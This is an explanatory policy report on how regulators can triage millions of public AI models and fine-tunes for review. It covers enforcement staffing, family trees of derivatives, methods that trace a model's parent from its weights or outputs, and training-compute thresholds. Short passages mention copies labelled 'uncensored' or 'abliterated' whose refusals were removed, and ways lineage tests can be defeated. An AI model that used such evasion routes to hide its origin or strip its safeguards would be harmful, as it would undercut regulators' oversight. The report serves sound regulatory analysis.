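# How regulators can choose which AI models and fine-tunes to review

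## What has to be reviewed, and who is there to review it

Triaging AI models means deciding which ones to review, in what order and how thoroughly. Regulators need to do this because the offices that test models for serious dangers, such as help with cyberattacks or biological weapons, are small, while millions of models are publicly available. Most are altered copies of other models, and many have hardly any users. A small number could do real damage if misused, but a model's name on a download page is a poor guide to whether it is one of them.

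### Models, copies and altered copies

A model is a program that turns an input, such as a question, into an output, such as an answer, through a long series of multiplications and additions. The numbers it multiplies by are its weights. During training, the developer runs huge amounts of text or images through the program and repeatedly adjusts the weights to improve the outputs. Qwen3.8-27B, which the Chinese company Alibaba released in August 2026, has roughly 27 billion weights. Anyone who has the file of weights effectively has the model. Some developers keep the file on their own servers and let customers use the model only by sending requests. Others publish the file, which makes the model open-weight and lets anyone download, run and change it.

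A base model is a model that people use to make other models, called derivatives. They usually do this by fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further, typically on far less data than the original training used. A hospital might fine-tune a general model on medical notes, while someone else might fine-tune the same model to stop it refusing dangerous requests. In both cases, the result is normally a complete new set of weights, as large as the original set.

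An adapter does much the same job with a small extra file. The common type, LoRA (low-rank adaptation), leaves the original weights unchanged and adds a correction to them when the model runs. For example, one block of weights might be a table W with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, or about 16.8 million numbers. The adapter stores two thin tables, B with 4,096 rows and 16 columns and A with 16 rows and 4,096 columns, and the model runs with W + BA in place of W. Together, the thin tables hold 131,072 numbers, less than 1% of the block they correct. An adapter is therefore cheap to train and easy to share, but it can't be used without its base model.

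Merging needs no training. The maker combines the weights of two models with the same architecture, in the simplest case by averaging each pair of corresponding weights. For a small model this takes minutes on an ordinary computer, and the maker often has little idea beforehand what the merged model will be good at.

A quantised copy of a model stores the same weights at lower precision. At 16 bits each, 27 billion weights take up 54 gigabytes; at 4 bits they take up 13.5, which fits on a good home computer. The copy usually behaves like a slightly worse version of the original, but many more people can run it.

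A deployment is a model's weights running on particular machines with particular instructions, tools and filters. A bank's customer-service assistant and a criminal's phishing script can be two deployments of the same weights file, and a reviewer who has tested the file has not yet tested either deployment. A "variant" is any distinct version of a model that someone can download or use, so the term covers all of these cases. A model family is a base model and all its derivatives.

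### How one release becomes thousands

Most people who make variants have ordinary reasons. CCPIT, China's trade-promotion council, describes a business around Qwen in which developers tune open models for particular industries and languages, compress them for personal computers and build them into applications. Developers can also apply one of these steps after another, which multiplies the number of variants. If users make 100 fine-tunes of one base model, and someone then makes five quantised copies of each fine-tune and of the original, there are 101 × 6 = 606 models, including the original. Merging the 100 fine-tunes in pairs could add another 4,950.

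Real families reach this scale. An undated table on Hugging Face, the main public site for sharing models, lists 134,553 derivatives of 271 Qwen base models, or about 500 each. Seven in ten are adapters. For Black Forest Labs, a German maker of image models, the table has 38,823 derivatives of only 17 base models, which comes to nearly 2,300 each, and almost all of them are adapters. (The column for merges reads zero for every organisation in the table. People do publish merges, so whoever built it must have counted them under another heading or left them out.)

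Modified copies of a model can appear within days. In late October 2026, Hugging Face's public listing, *Models*, included a release by the Chinese developer DeepSeek that had last been updated eleven days earlier. The same page already showed a quantised copy from another group, with more than ten times the original's downloads, and two copies that their uploaders had labelled "uncensored" or "abliterated". Both labels mean that someone has tried to remove the model's refusals. One of those two copies had been up for at least ten days. An office that reviewed only DeepSeek's own upload would have tested a version that had fewer downloads than the quantised copy and still had its refusals in place.

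The supply of variants depends on AI agents as well as people. In September 2026, software that identified itself as an AI agent created about one in seven new repositories on Hugging Face, according to 凤凰网's *Hugging Face报告* (2026), a Chinese account of the company's fall report. A repository is a project folder that may hold a model, a dataset or a small application, so the share for models alone could be higher or lower.

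### The number of public models

Hugging Face's counter showed 3,192,960 models in late October 2026. Hugging Face (2026) reported in spring that the number had nearly doubled over the previous year and had passed two million in 2025. *Open Models Are Becoming Infrastructure, Not Just Alternatives*, from theCUBE Research, puts the total at 2.43 million in January 2026 and 2.96 million in August. Given the near doubling, the site probably held 1.2 or 1.3 million models at the end of 2024, so the total has grown to about two and a half times that size in under two years.

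Between January and August the site gained 530,000 models, roughly 2,500 a day. At that pace a year brings about 900,000.

The counter both undercounts and overcounts the models a regulator might need to review. It leaves out models that developers keep on their own servers and models on other download sites. Alibaba told Fortune (2026) that its Qwen models had more than 300,000 derivatives, while Hugging Face's summer report, which Constellation Research quotes, found 151,448 on its own site. Part of that gap may come from different ways of counting, and part from copies hosted elsewhere. The three million also include abandoned experiments and near-duplicates that a regulator would have no reason to review. Nobody has a good figure for how many variants are both distinct and in real use.

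### The offices that do the reviewing

The European Union has the strongest legal powers of the three bodies that matter most here. The European Commission's AI Office enforces the EU AI Act's rules on general-purpose AI models, the Act's term for models that can do a wide range of tasks competently. Its evaluation unit had 36 staff in July 2026, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). Since 2 August the office has been able to demand documents, run its own evaluations, request access to models and fine companies up to 3% of their worldwide turnover. As a last resort, it can take a model off the market.

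The office has started to use these powers, though so far mostly by asking questions. It sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, and by November the Commission was pressing OpenAI and Anthropic for details of recent safety incidents. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) summarises an open letter to EU leaders, which points out that the Act's most demanding duties rest on what companies declare about themselves. The signatories want the EU to be able to check those declarations, for instance on computing used and on test results. Until it can, the office partly depends on the companies it supervises to learn which models deserve its attention.

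Eight think tanks have asked the Commission to raise the staff from 36 to 160 by 2030. In the Czech commentary *EU AI Act má 36 úředníků* (2026), AI Founders expects that enforcement with the present staff will be selective and will start from complaints. Under that form of triage, complainants would choose what gets reviewed.

The American body is the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), a division of the Commerce Department that was until recently called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. It gets $10 million a year, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). It has no permanent head. One director lost the job within days of being hired in April 2026, and his successor resigned after a few months. The center has also stopped publishing its findings, so regulators elsewhere can no longer use them to decide what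 to skip. In October the administration planned to move three of its senior officials to the White House, according to a report by The Information cited in Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026). Companies voluntarily agree to share details of their models with CAISSI and to follow government guidelines for testing. In September President Trump asked the leading companies to police themselves more under a new voluntary pact, and his administration has not said how it will monitor them.

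ABC News puts the UK AI Security Institute's budget at about eight times CAISSI's, which implies something like $80 million a year. The British government set up the institute in 2023 as a research body, without legal power to demand a model or keep one off the market. It has tested models before their release by agreement with the developers.

No law obliges any of these bodies to examine every file on Hugging Face, and none of them could.

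### An example office

An imagined regulator has 30 reviewers, close to the size of the EU unit. Each works 200 days a year, which gives 6,000 reviewer-days. One million new variants appear in its field each year, slightly more than the recent growth of Hugging Face alone. Of these, 1,000 (an assumed figure) are dangerous, meaning that specialists who examined them in depth would find an ability, or a missing safeguard, serious enough to act on. A real office would not know how many dangerous variants it faced, which is much of the reason triage is difficult.

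A full review is an in-depth evaluation by specialists with access to the model and its documentation. In the example office it takes 100 reviewer-days, say five people for four weeks, so the office can complete at most 60 a year:

6,000 reviewer-days ÷ 100 reviewer-days per review = 60 reviews

Sixty reviews a year cover one new variant in about 16,700. If the office picked variants at random, it could expect to find 60 × 0.001 = 0.06 dangerous ones a year, or about one every 17 years. Even if every review went to a dangerous variant, 940 of the 1,000 would remain unreviewed. Qwen alone gained between 180 and 210 derivatives a day in the first seven months of 2026, according to Constellation Research, so one day's additions to that family would take the office about three years to review. With 160 reviewers, the number the think tanks want for Brussels, the office could complete 320 reviews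 a year.

At the other extreme, the office could divide its time equally among all the variants. Six thousand eight-hour days spread over a million variants is just under three minutes each, enough to read a description and look at a file name.

Hugging Face reports that interest in an open model tends to peak almost immediately after release and lasts about six weeks on average. A four-week review that begins two weeks after release would therefore end about when interest in the average model does. The office has to choose which variants to review soon after release, when it knows least about them.

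### The two errors

In triage, the office can miss a dangerous variant or spend time on a harmless one, which is a false alarm. Reducing one error usually increases the other, because the signs that reviewers sort by are imperfect. For example, dangerous variants probably have "uncensored" in their names more often than harmless ones do, but plenty of people want an uncensored model for writing crime fiction.

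Suppose the office combines its signs into a single risk score, and a reviewer spends half an hour on every variant above some cut-off. The shares below are invented, but the pattern is typical when the scores of dangerous and harmless variants overlap.

| | High cut-off | Low cut-off |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous variants flagged, of 1,000 | 500 | 900 |
| Dangerous variants missed | 500 | 100 |
| Harmless variants flagged, of 999,000 | 9,990 | 99,900 |
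| Reviewer-days for half an hour each | 656 | 6,300 |

Lowering the cut-off catches 400 more dangerous variants but also flags almost 90,000 more harmless ones. Spending half an hour on each would take more time than the office has in a year, leaving none for full reviews. Harmless variants outnumber dangerous ones by 999 to 1, so wrongly flagging even a small share of them gives the staff more cases than they can handle. Missing fewer dangerous variants while also flagging fewer harmless ones requires a sign that separates the two groups more cleanly.

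Misses and false alarms do unequal harm. A miss may be permanent, because no regulator can recall the copies of an open-weight model once people have downloaded it. A false alarm that reaches full review wastes 100 reviewer-days, one-sixtieth of the year's capacity. With a fixed staff, false alarms also cause misses, because those days could have gone to reviewing something dangerous. Managers can see false alarms in their office's timesheets, but they may learn of a miss only after someone has been harmed. If they act on what they can see, they will tend to set the cut-off too high.

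Regulators have three main methods for choosing what to review. A compute threshold selects models trained with more than a set amount of computation, on the theory that the most capable models need the most. Risk-based sampling picks variants partly at random, with those that look riskier more likely to be chosen. Automated screening runs a quick test on large numbers of variants and sends the suspicious ones to a human reviewer.

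## Listing the models and tracing which came from which

To choose which models to review, a regulator first needs a list of them. It also needs to know each model's parent, meaning the model its maker started from. A dangerous ability in a base model can carry over to models derived from it, so a regulator that knows which models are related can consider reviewing them together.

### Where the list comes from

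Legal notifications give the shortest list. Under Article 52 of the EU AI Act, a developer must notify the Commission within two weeks once a general-purpose model meets the Act's compute threshold for systemic risk, or once the developer knows it will. The AI Office can then ask for documentation of the model's architecture, size, training data and training compute. A notification also identifies a company answerable for the model, which a download page often doesn't. But the duty covers only very large training runs, so the list leaves out almost all derivatives. Developers also calculate the compute themselves.

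Public hubs give a far longer list. Anyone can automatically retrieve each model's name, uploader, upload date, licence, task and downloads from Hugging Face, plus its parent model if the uploader has declared one. The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries, already builds an inventory this way and updates it every quarter. In its methodological note, the OECD warns of double counting, because the method can't tell when one upload derives from another. Only about 13% of the models with an upload date also had a figure for their size. The OECD estimates training costs as if every model were trained from scratch, so its estimates are probably too high for fine-tunes.

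Companies that host models or sell access to them know which ones people use, and how heavily, because they bill for it. They rarely publish these records, so a regulator has to ask for them or have the legal power to demand them. The records also have gaps, because a cloud company that rents out machines by the hour may not know what its customers run on them, and a customer who brings a model can give it any name.

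The office then has to combine the three lists. A hash is a short code computed from a file's contents. Files with the same hash are exact copies and can share one entry. Changing a single weight changes the hash, so this step finds re-uploads but no other derivatives.

### The family trees that uploaders declare

Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025), in *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, drew family trees for the 1.86 million models then on Hugging Face. They downloaded every model's record and looked for tags that named a parent model. Each tag became a link from parent to child, labelled as a fine-tune, adapter, quantised copy or merge. They also downloaded the model cards, which are the descriptions that uploaders write for their models' pages. The records and cards came to about 10 gigabytes, so a regulator could keep them all on a laptop.

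One of their trees starts from Granite 3.1, a language model from IBM, and has 146 derivatives. Granite 3.1 has 18 children, 13 of them quantised copies and five fine-tunes. Only two of the fine-tunes have children, and the other 128 derivatives all descend from those two.

Most trees are broad and shallow, though a few branches run to nearly 40 generations. The study counted 191,072 links from a parent to a fine-tuned child. In 21% of cases the parent was itself a declared fine-tune, and in 6% the grandparent was too. Language models have deeper trees than vision models. *We Should Chart an Atlas of All the World's Models* (Horwitz, Kurer and colleagues, 2025) found that 55% of language models were one step from their base model, compared with 96% of vision models. A regulator that looked only at the direct children of base models would miss some widely used models. *Economies of Open Intelligence*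 (Longpre and colleagues, 2025) found that 7% of downloads went to models at least two steps from a base.

Laufer and colleagues compared 320,065 pairs of parent and derivative models and found that the licences differed in 15% of them, with the derivative's usually more permissive. Google's Gemma licence, for example, requires anyone who distributes a derivative to pass on the licence, and restricts sexually explicit uses. When makers of derivatives replace it, they most often choose the Apache 2.0 or MIT licence, which have no such terms. According to the conference version of *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, such changes often breach the original licence. The licence on a derivative's page is therefore poor evidence of what its maker was allowed to do.

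Documentation also gets thinner. A parent's model card is on average about twice as long as its child's, and about 30% of derivatives have cards with wording such as "automatically generated". Laufer and colleagues report that 67% of models have a card, while Horwitz and colleagues report less than half. The 67% figure is better because Laufer and colleagues fetched and counted the cards, but some of those cards are only a few characters long.

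The main weakness of these trees is that they contain only declared links, and fewer than 30% of models name a parent, according to Horwitz and colleagues. Some of the others have no parent because they were trained from scratch, but many are unlabelled derivatives. In addition, 1,612 of the 33,870 models named as parents were no longer on the site, and the removal of one version of the image model Stable Diffusion left 3,038 broken references.

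### Which base models have the most derivatives

Alibaba's Qwen has the largest family, with the 151,448 derivatives mentioned earlier. Google came second with 82,506. Qwen's total was 2.6 times Meta's and 4.7 times the number for Meta's Llama models, according to the same Hugging Face report, which Constellation Research quotes. That works out at about 58,000 for Meta, including about 32,000 for Llama.

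Unsloth was third. This community account publishes compressed and ready-to-tune copies of other developers' models, and many of its uploads are copies of Qwen. Someone who fine-tunes one of them may name Unsloth's copy as the parent, so a regulator has to follow the links back to the original developer to see how large Qwen's family is.

The totals also depend on what counts as a derivative. In March, Hugging Face counted more than 113,000 models in Qwen's family, or over 200,000 if it included every model with a Qwen tag. The developer with the most derivatives overall may not own the individual model with the most. In Laufer and colleagues' data, the individual model with the most derivatives was FLUX.1-dev, an image model from Black Forest Labs.

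### Recovering a parent from the weights

If the uploader hasn't declared a model's parent, a regulator can often find it by comparing weights. Fine-tuning usually changes each weight only slightly, so a fine-tuned model's weights stay close to its parent's. The weights of separately trained models are much further apart, even when the models share an architecture.

*Unsupervised Model Tree Heritage Recovery* (Horwitz, Shul and Hoshen, 2024) turned this into a method called MoTHer. It measures the distance between two models' weights in each layer and averages it over the layers. For adapters it uses a sharper measure, the rank of the difference between two models, which is roughly the number of independent patterns in that difference. An adapter with 16 columns, like the one in the earlier example, changes a block of weights by a table of rank 16 at most. Two such adapters on the same base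 can differ by a rank of up to 32, so siblings tend to be further from each other than from their parent.

Distance can't show which of two models came first. For that the method uses kurtosis, a measure of how extreme the outlying values in a set of numbers are:

kurtosis = E[(w − μ)⁴] ÷ (E[(w − μ)²])²

Here w is a weight, μ is the average weight in the layer, and E is the average over the layer. Kurtosis tends to rise during general training and fall during specialised fine-tuning, so if two models are linked by fine-tuning, the one with higher kurtosis is probably the parent. An algorithm then chooses the tree with the smallest total distance, adding a penalty for each link whose direction conflicts with the change in kurtosis expected from the training. The user must specify which kind of training each model had.

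On sets of 105 vision models that the researchers had fine-tuned themselves, MoTHer got between 83% and 100% of the links right. It did worst when a set mixed adapters with full fine-tunes, as real hubs do. It did much worse on real families, where Horwitz and colleagues tested it for their atlas against a new procedure of their own:

1. Sort the models by upload date. In 99.7% of declared pairs, the parent went up first.
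2. Measure the distances between models, using a sample of 100 neurons from each to save time.
3. Treat exact duplicates and quantised copies as childless, since more than 99% of quantised copies have no declared children.
4. For each remaining model, find its five nearest neighbours. If the nearest in weights are also the nearest in time, they are probably successive saves from one training run, so link the model to the closest. Otherwise they are probably siblings, so link it to the oldest.
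5. For merges, take the parents from the model card, where merging software usually lists them.

| Share of links correct | Qwen2.5-0.5B | Llama-3.2-1B | Stable Diffusion 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Giving every model the most common parent | 15% | 25% | 37% |
| MoTHer | 33% | 19% | 51% |
| The atlas procedure | 79% | 80% | 85% |

If each link has an 80% chance of being right and the errors are independent, a chain of three links is entirely right only about half the time (0.8³ = 0.51). Finding a model's family is easier than finding its exact parent, and the family is enough for many of an office's decisions. MoTHer sorted its test models into families without error.

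The atlas procedure needs reliable upload dates, and it can't find a parent model that is no longer on the site. It also compares weights position by position, so someone could defeat it by rearranging the weights in a way that leaves the model's outputs unchanged. *Training Leaves Traces* (Thakur and Khoury, 2026) presents a test whose score stayed the same after such rearrangements. The test also distinguished true descendants from distilled models, which developers train to imitate another model's outputs without copying its weights. However, it works only on models with compatible architectures.

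Ritch (2026), in *Spanner*, compares models of different shapes. His method expresses each layer's weights in terms of the tokens (words or pieces of words) that both models share, then calculates an angle between the models. The angle is zero for an exact copy and close to a right angle for unrelated models, but it doesn't show which model came from the other. On a benchmark of 60 related and 90 unrelated pairs, the method caught 97% of the related ones with a 1% false-alarm rate. One of its two misses was a small Llama model made by pruning a larger one and then distilling it at length. The other was probably an error in the benchmark, which seems to have listed the wrong parent. Ritch also found several models on Hugging Face whose declared parents look wrong, so an office should check some declared links too.

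*modelDNA* (Bin Adil and Aamir, 2026) describes what may be the most practical tool for a small office. The tool reads 100 to 300 megabytes from fixed places in a model's file, which might be 15 gigabytes in full, and compares them with stored samples from 37 base models. This takes about two minutes on a laptop, and the tool gives no verdict when the evidence is weak. In a test on real models, it found the right parent for all 13 derivatives and raised no false alarms in 107 comparisons between unrelated models. The test was small, so the true false-alarm rate could still be nearly 3%.

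modelDNA can also work out the recipe of a merge. If a weight is 0.54 in one parent, 0.48 in the other and 0.522 in the merged model, the mixture is 70% of the first and 30% of the second, because 0.7 × 0.54 + 0.3 × 0.48 = 0.522. The tool fits the mixture to about half a million such positions. For one merge with a published recipe, its estimates came within 0.011 of the true proportions. It needs samples from the parents, and it rejects merges that change the number of layers.

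In the example office, about 700,000 of the million new variants a year would arrive without a declared parent. Scanning them at two minutes each would occupy three computers for a year, assuming the tool worked on every kind of model (modelDNA handles only language models). Staff time is the tighter limit. If 5% of the scans were inconclusive and a reviewer spent ten minutes on each, those 35,000 cases would take 729 reviewer-days, an eighth of the office's capacity. The office would do better to leave most of them unresolved and review only the variants that many people use.

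### Recovering a parent from the outputs

When a company offers a model only through an interface, an outside reviewer can't read its weights but can compare its answers with those of a suspected parent. In *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models*, Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena (2025) send the same random prompts to both models and count how often they produce the same next token. They then repeat the comparison using control models that are similar to the suspected parent but unrelated to the model under test. They conclude that the tested model is a derivative only if it agrees with the suspected parent significantly more often than with every control.

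Suppose a hosted model agrees with the suspected parent on 520 of 1,000 prompts and with the closest control on 410. The average rate of agreement is 0.465, and the standard test for comparing two proportions gives

z = (0.52 − 0.41) ÷ √(2 × 0.465 × 0.535 ÷ 1,000) ≈ 4.9

Testing against many controls makes a false positive more likely, so the researchers require stronger evidence as the number of controls grows. With ten controls, the strictest comparison requires a z-score of about 2.6, and this result is well above that.

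With 3,000 prompts per model, the test found 80% to 90% of the derivatives in the two test collections, and 90% to 95% of its identifications were correct. With more prompts, it finds more derivatives but also picks up unrelated models that behave alike. Accuracy depends heavily on the choice of controls. With only four random controls for a varied collection of small models, fewer than 10% of the identifications were correct. Heavy fine-tuning can also cause the test to miss a real parent.

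A more common problem is that base models usually receive plain text, while chat models receive prompts in a special format. Zhang, Safronov and Martin (2026), in *Stemma*, found that this mismatch made the earlier test perform at roughly chance. Their own test checks whether a suspect model repeats its supposed parent's mistakes. From 3,000 multiple-choice questions, they pick 40 that the parent consistently and confidently gets wrong in a way that an unrelated model seldom does. They ask the suspect model these questions with the options in different orders and count how many answers match the parent's. Across 770 pairs of models, the test identified 87.8% of the related pairs with a 1% false-alarm rate. It doesn't suit models too weak to answer multiple-choice questions reliably, and a developer who knew where the questions came from could train a model to answer them differently. The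 researchers advise against basing enforcement on the score alone.

Suppose the example office is looking for descendants of one dangerous base model among 1,000 hosted models, of which 50 are descendants. At Stemma's reported rates, it would find 44 of them, miss six and wrongly flag nine or ten other models. At 38 seconds per model, the queries would take about 11 hours. Checking each model against 37 possible parents would produce more false matches. If the errors are independent, an unrelated model has a 31% chance of at least one false match (1 − 0.99³⁷ = 0.31). The office would need a stricter cut-off, which would make it miss more real descendants.

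### What no public list shows

All these methods need a file to read or a model to query, and for many variants, neither is available. A company that fine-tunes an open model on its own documents and runs it on its own machines has no reason to tell anyone. Horwitz and colleagues believe private collections hold many more models than public ones, though they give no count.

Some developers also let customers fine-tune a closed model through an interface. The customer uploads examples, and the developer trains the altered version and keeps its weights. No hub lists these fine-tunes, but the developer has a record of each one, so a regulator with the power to demand documents could at least learn how many there are and which models they started from.

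A model that a developer uses only internally, say to write code or run experiments, may have no public page and no outside users. A regulator may not learn that the model exists unless the developer has to report it or chooses to.

Copies of open-weight models can also outlast the page they came from. When Ritch needed MPT-7B, a language model that was no longer at its original address on Hugging Face, he used a copy that another user had uploaded. That copy was on a public hub, where an office could find it. But someone who passes on a file privately or through a file-sharing network leaves no entry on any hub.

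## Setting a training-compute threshold

Regulators can quickly shorten a list of three million models by setting a training-compute threshold and looking only at the models above it. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). Because the numbers are so large, laws write them as powers of ten. The number 10²⁵ is a 1 followed by 25 zeros, and 10²⁶ is ten times as large.

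### Estimating a model's training compute

For most language models, a rough estimate needs only two numbers:

training compute ≈ 6 × weights × training tokens

The 6 is the number of operations per weight for each token. To process a token, the model multiplies each weight by a number and adds the result to a running total, which makes two operations. Working out how to adjust the weights takes about four more. A model with 70 billion weights and 15 trillion training tokens, the dimensions of Meta's Llama 3 70B, therefore took

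6 × (70 × 10⁹) × (15 × 10¹²) = 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP

That is above the EU's threshold for general-purpose models (10²³) and below its threshold for presumed systemic risk (10²⁵). If Meta had trained the same model on 24 trillion tokens, its training compute would have exceeded the higher threshold.

For models that use only some of their weights to process each token, the training-compute formula should include only those active weights. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, for example, has 117 billion weights but uses only 5.1 billion for each token (Ruiloba Portilla, *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, 2026). Using the total would overstate its training compute by a factor of about 23.

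A regulator can also estimate training compute from the hardware, by multiplying the number of chips by their speed, the training time and the share of their capacity that the training used. Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) explain this method in *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study for the European Commission. According to Heim and Koessler (2024), in a paper also called *Training Compute Thresholds*, an Nvidia A100 chip running at full speed for a week performs 1.9 × 10²⁰ operations. At 40% of full speed (an assumed figure), training the 70-billion-weight model would take about 83,000 chip-weeks, or 8,000 chips for a little over ten weeks.

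The two estimates should roughly agree, so the regulator can check one against the other. If a developer declares 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, enough to occupy 8,000 of its chips for ten weeks, but its cloud bills show that it rented them for 20, the regulator should ask what it used them for in the other ten. Undeclared training runs are harder to find. For those, Erben and colleagues discuss protecting whistleblowers and monitoring large computing clusters.

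Many developers publish neither their token counts nor their chip use. For their models, the research group Epoch AI estimates training compute from benchmark scores, by comparing each model with others whose compute it knows. When Epoch AI tested this method on models with known compute, the estimates were wrong by a factor of 2.2 on average. For Llama 3 70B, the method gave 2.0 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which is three times the actual figure and above the EU threshold, while the actual figure is below it. Outsiders can therefore tell from benchmarks that a model is near a threshold, but often not whether it is above or below.

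Rules and proposals also differ on which computation to count. The EU AI Act's recitals include everything a developer does to improve a model before release, such as fine-tuning it and generating artificial training data. Heim and Koessler would count only pre-training, the long initial run on general data. In 2024 they found that fine-tuning usually added about 1%, and 14% in the largest ordinary case they knew of. That argument is weaker now, because xAI reportedly spent about as much compute on reinforcement learning for Grok 4 as on pre-training (Ord, 2025, *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*), so leaving out the later stages would halve the figure. Erben and colleagues suggest counting all computation that directly contributes to changing the released model's weights, unless a written rule excludes it. This is the better rule for developers that now train in several stages.

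### The thresholds and the duties they trigger

| | Threshold (FLOP) | Status in December 2026 | Main duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU, general-purpose models | 10²³ | In force | Document the model, inform companies that build on it, have a copyright policy, publish a summary of the training data |
| EU, presumed systemic risk | 10²⁵ | In force | Also notify the Commission, evaluate the model, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, secure the model |
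| California, SB 53 | 10²⁶ | In force since January 2026 | Publish a safety framework and a report on each new model, report critical safety incidents |
| South Korea, AI Basic Act | 10²⁶ | In force since January 2026 | Assess and reduce risks throughout the model's life, run a risk-management system |
| New York, RAISE Act | 10²⁶ | Takes effect 1 January 2027 | Register, publish a safety framework, report incidents within 72 hours |

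The two EU figures have different legal weight. The lower one comes from the Commission's guidelines and is only indicative. It applies to models that can generate language, images or video, and developers of free and open-source models are exempt from some of the duties. The higher one, 10²⁵, is a presumption in the Act itself. Under Article 51, which Prighter's *Chapter 5 (Art. 51 — 56)* reproduces, the Commission can also designate a model below 10²⁵ if its capabilities or impact are equivalent, so it doesn't have to wait for a new threshold when it finds a dangerous small model. It can designate a model on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel.

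The American state laws add a test of company size. New York's law applies to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue and sets fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026). California imposes its heaviest duties only on companies above the same revenue threshold. A well-funded start-up with few customers could therefore train a very large model and avoid most of the obligations.

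New York's financial regulator has opened registration under the RAISE Act, and the state's attorney general announced an enforcement unit on 17 November. EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* gives 1 January 2027 as both the registration deadline and the date the law takes effect, though some press reports describe the law as already in effect. A similar Illinois law, SB 315, also takes effect in 2027.

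Congress could still override the states. In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, drafted a bill that would pre-empt state AI laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). A Senate draft in September would also override state laws, and would create a duty of care for AI companies and let the federal government block unsafe models (Stan, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, 2026). Both were still proposals in early December, when Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, was calling for federal legislation.

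On 30 November, David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, criticized a proposed federal threshold of 10²⁵ FLOPs. He pointed out that leading models now use roughly 10²⁷, a hundred times as much, as EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* reports. He argued that the rule would burden small developers, while large ones could easily absorb the cost.

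### The case for using compute

Heim and Koessler argue that training compute is the best measure available for choosing which general-purpose models to examine more closely, mainly because it tracks capability. Researchers have repeatedly found that a model's prediction errors fall in a regular way as training compute grows, a pattern known as a scaling law. Both useful abilities and harmful ones, such as finding weaknesses in software, tend to improve too. More capable models also attract more users, so more people suffer if something goes wrong.

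Training compute is a much weaker guide to any particular ability than to overall capability. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, a law-journal article, gives the example of arithmetic in early versions of GPT-3. The smaller versions could barely do it, and performance jumped at about 2 × 10²² FLOP. A regulator can infer from a compute figure that a model is probably among the strongest of its time, but not that it can help someone build a weapon.

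A compute threshold also lets a regulator act early. Developers have to plan their compute before renting or buying chips, so they can tell a regulator about a large model months before release. Erben and colleagues propose requiring notice when the developer commits resources to pre-training. A regulator that relies on capability tests has to wait until the model exists, and one that relies on user numbers has to wait until the model is released, which may be too late if its weights are open.

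Compute is also easy to check. The calculation takes minutes, compared with 100 reviewer-days for a full review in the example office, and a cloud company can confirm how many chips a customer used without seeing the model. Developers have little reason to stay under the threshold by using less compute, because they would normally get a weaker model. Because compute costs money, a high threshold also spares students and small firms. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet took 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train, and Amodei has said that the training cost a few tens of millions of dollars. A run at 10²⁵ FLOP would then have cost something like $10 million in 2024.

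Heim and Koessler want regulators to use training compute as a first filter, to decide who must notify them and which models need testing. Compute does not measure danger, so the safeguards a developer must adopt would depend on the test results. A harmless model above the threshold would take up perhaps a day or two of the regulator's time if the threshold triggers only a notification, but 100 days if it triggers a full review.

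### How many models are above the threshold

Epoch AI has identified 33 publicly known models trained with at least 10²⁵ FLOP, and another 22 that it could not rule out, in a count that runs to about mid-2025. It labels only nine of the 33 estimates "high-precision" and ten speculative. For eight of those ten, it gives no figure, but inferred from the model's quality and the developer's resources that the model must be above the threshold. Mistral Large, estimated at 1.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, could easily be below it.

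The number will grow quickly, because the threshold is fixed while training runs get larger. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, forecast the growth in three steps:

1. Project the world's total AI computing, which they expect to grow about fourfold a year.
2. Assume that 40% of it goes into training models for release, falling to 30% from 2027.
3. Divide that amount among models of different sizes in the same pattern as in 2017–2023, and count the models above each threshold. In 2023, for example, models within a factor of ten of the largest received about 90% of the total.

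Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projects the size of the year's largest training run from investment, chip prices and training time. It then assumes that the sizes of the year's other models will be distributed below that maximum as they were in the past.

| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 10²⁵ by the end of 2028 (Kumar and Manning) | 103 | 165 | 306 |
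| Above 10²⁶ by the end of 2028 (Kumar and Manning) | 45 | 81 | 148 |
| Above 10²⁶ by 2030 (Epoch AI) | 61 | 235 | 528 |
| Within a factor of ten of the largest run, new each year (Kumar and Manning) | 6 | 14–16 | 35 |

Kumar and Manning's low and high figures mark a 90% confidence interval, while Epoch AI's come from a cautious and an aggressive investment scenario. Epoch AI's middle projection for the start of 2027 was about 30 models above 10²⁶. That may prove too high. The middle scenario has the largest run growing 4.6-fold a year, which would have taken it from Grok-3's 4.6 × 10²⁶ in February 2025 to about 7 × 10²⁷ by now. Participants in the American debate put the largest run at 10²⁷, though that is a round number and developers rarely confirm such estimates.

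Both forecasts rest on Epoch AI's database of notable models, which leaves out many smaller ones. Epoch AI knew of at least 324 models that were probably above 10²³ FLOP, but fewer than half met its criteria for notability. Neither forecast counts derivatives separately, so R1, which DeepSeek made by further training V3, doesn't add to the total.

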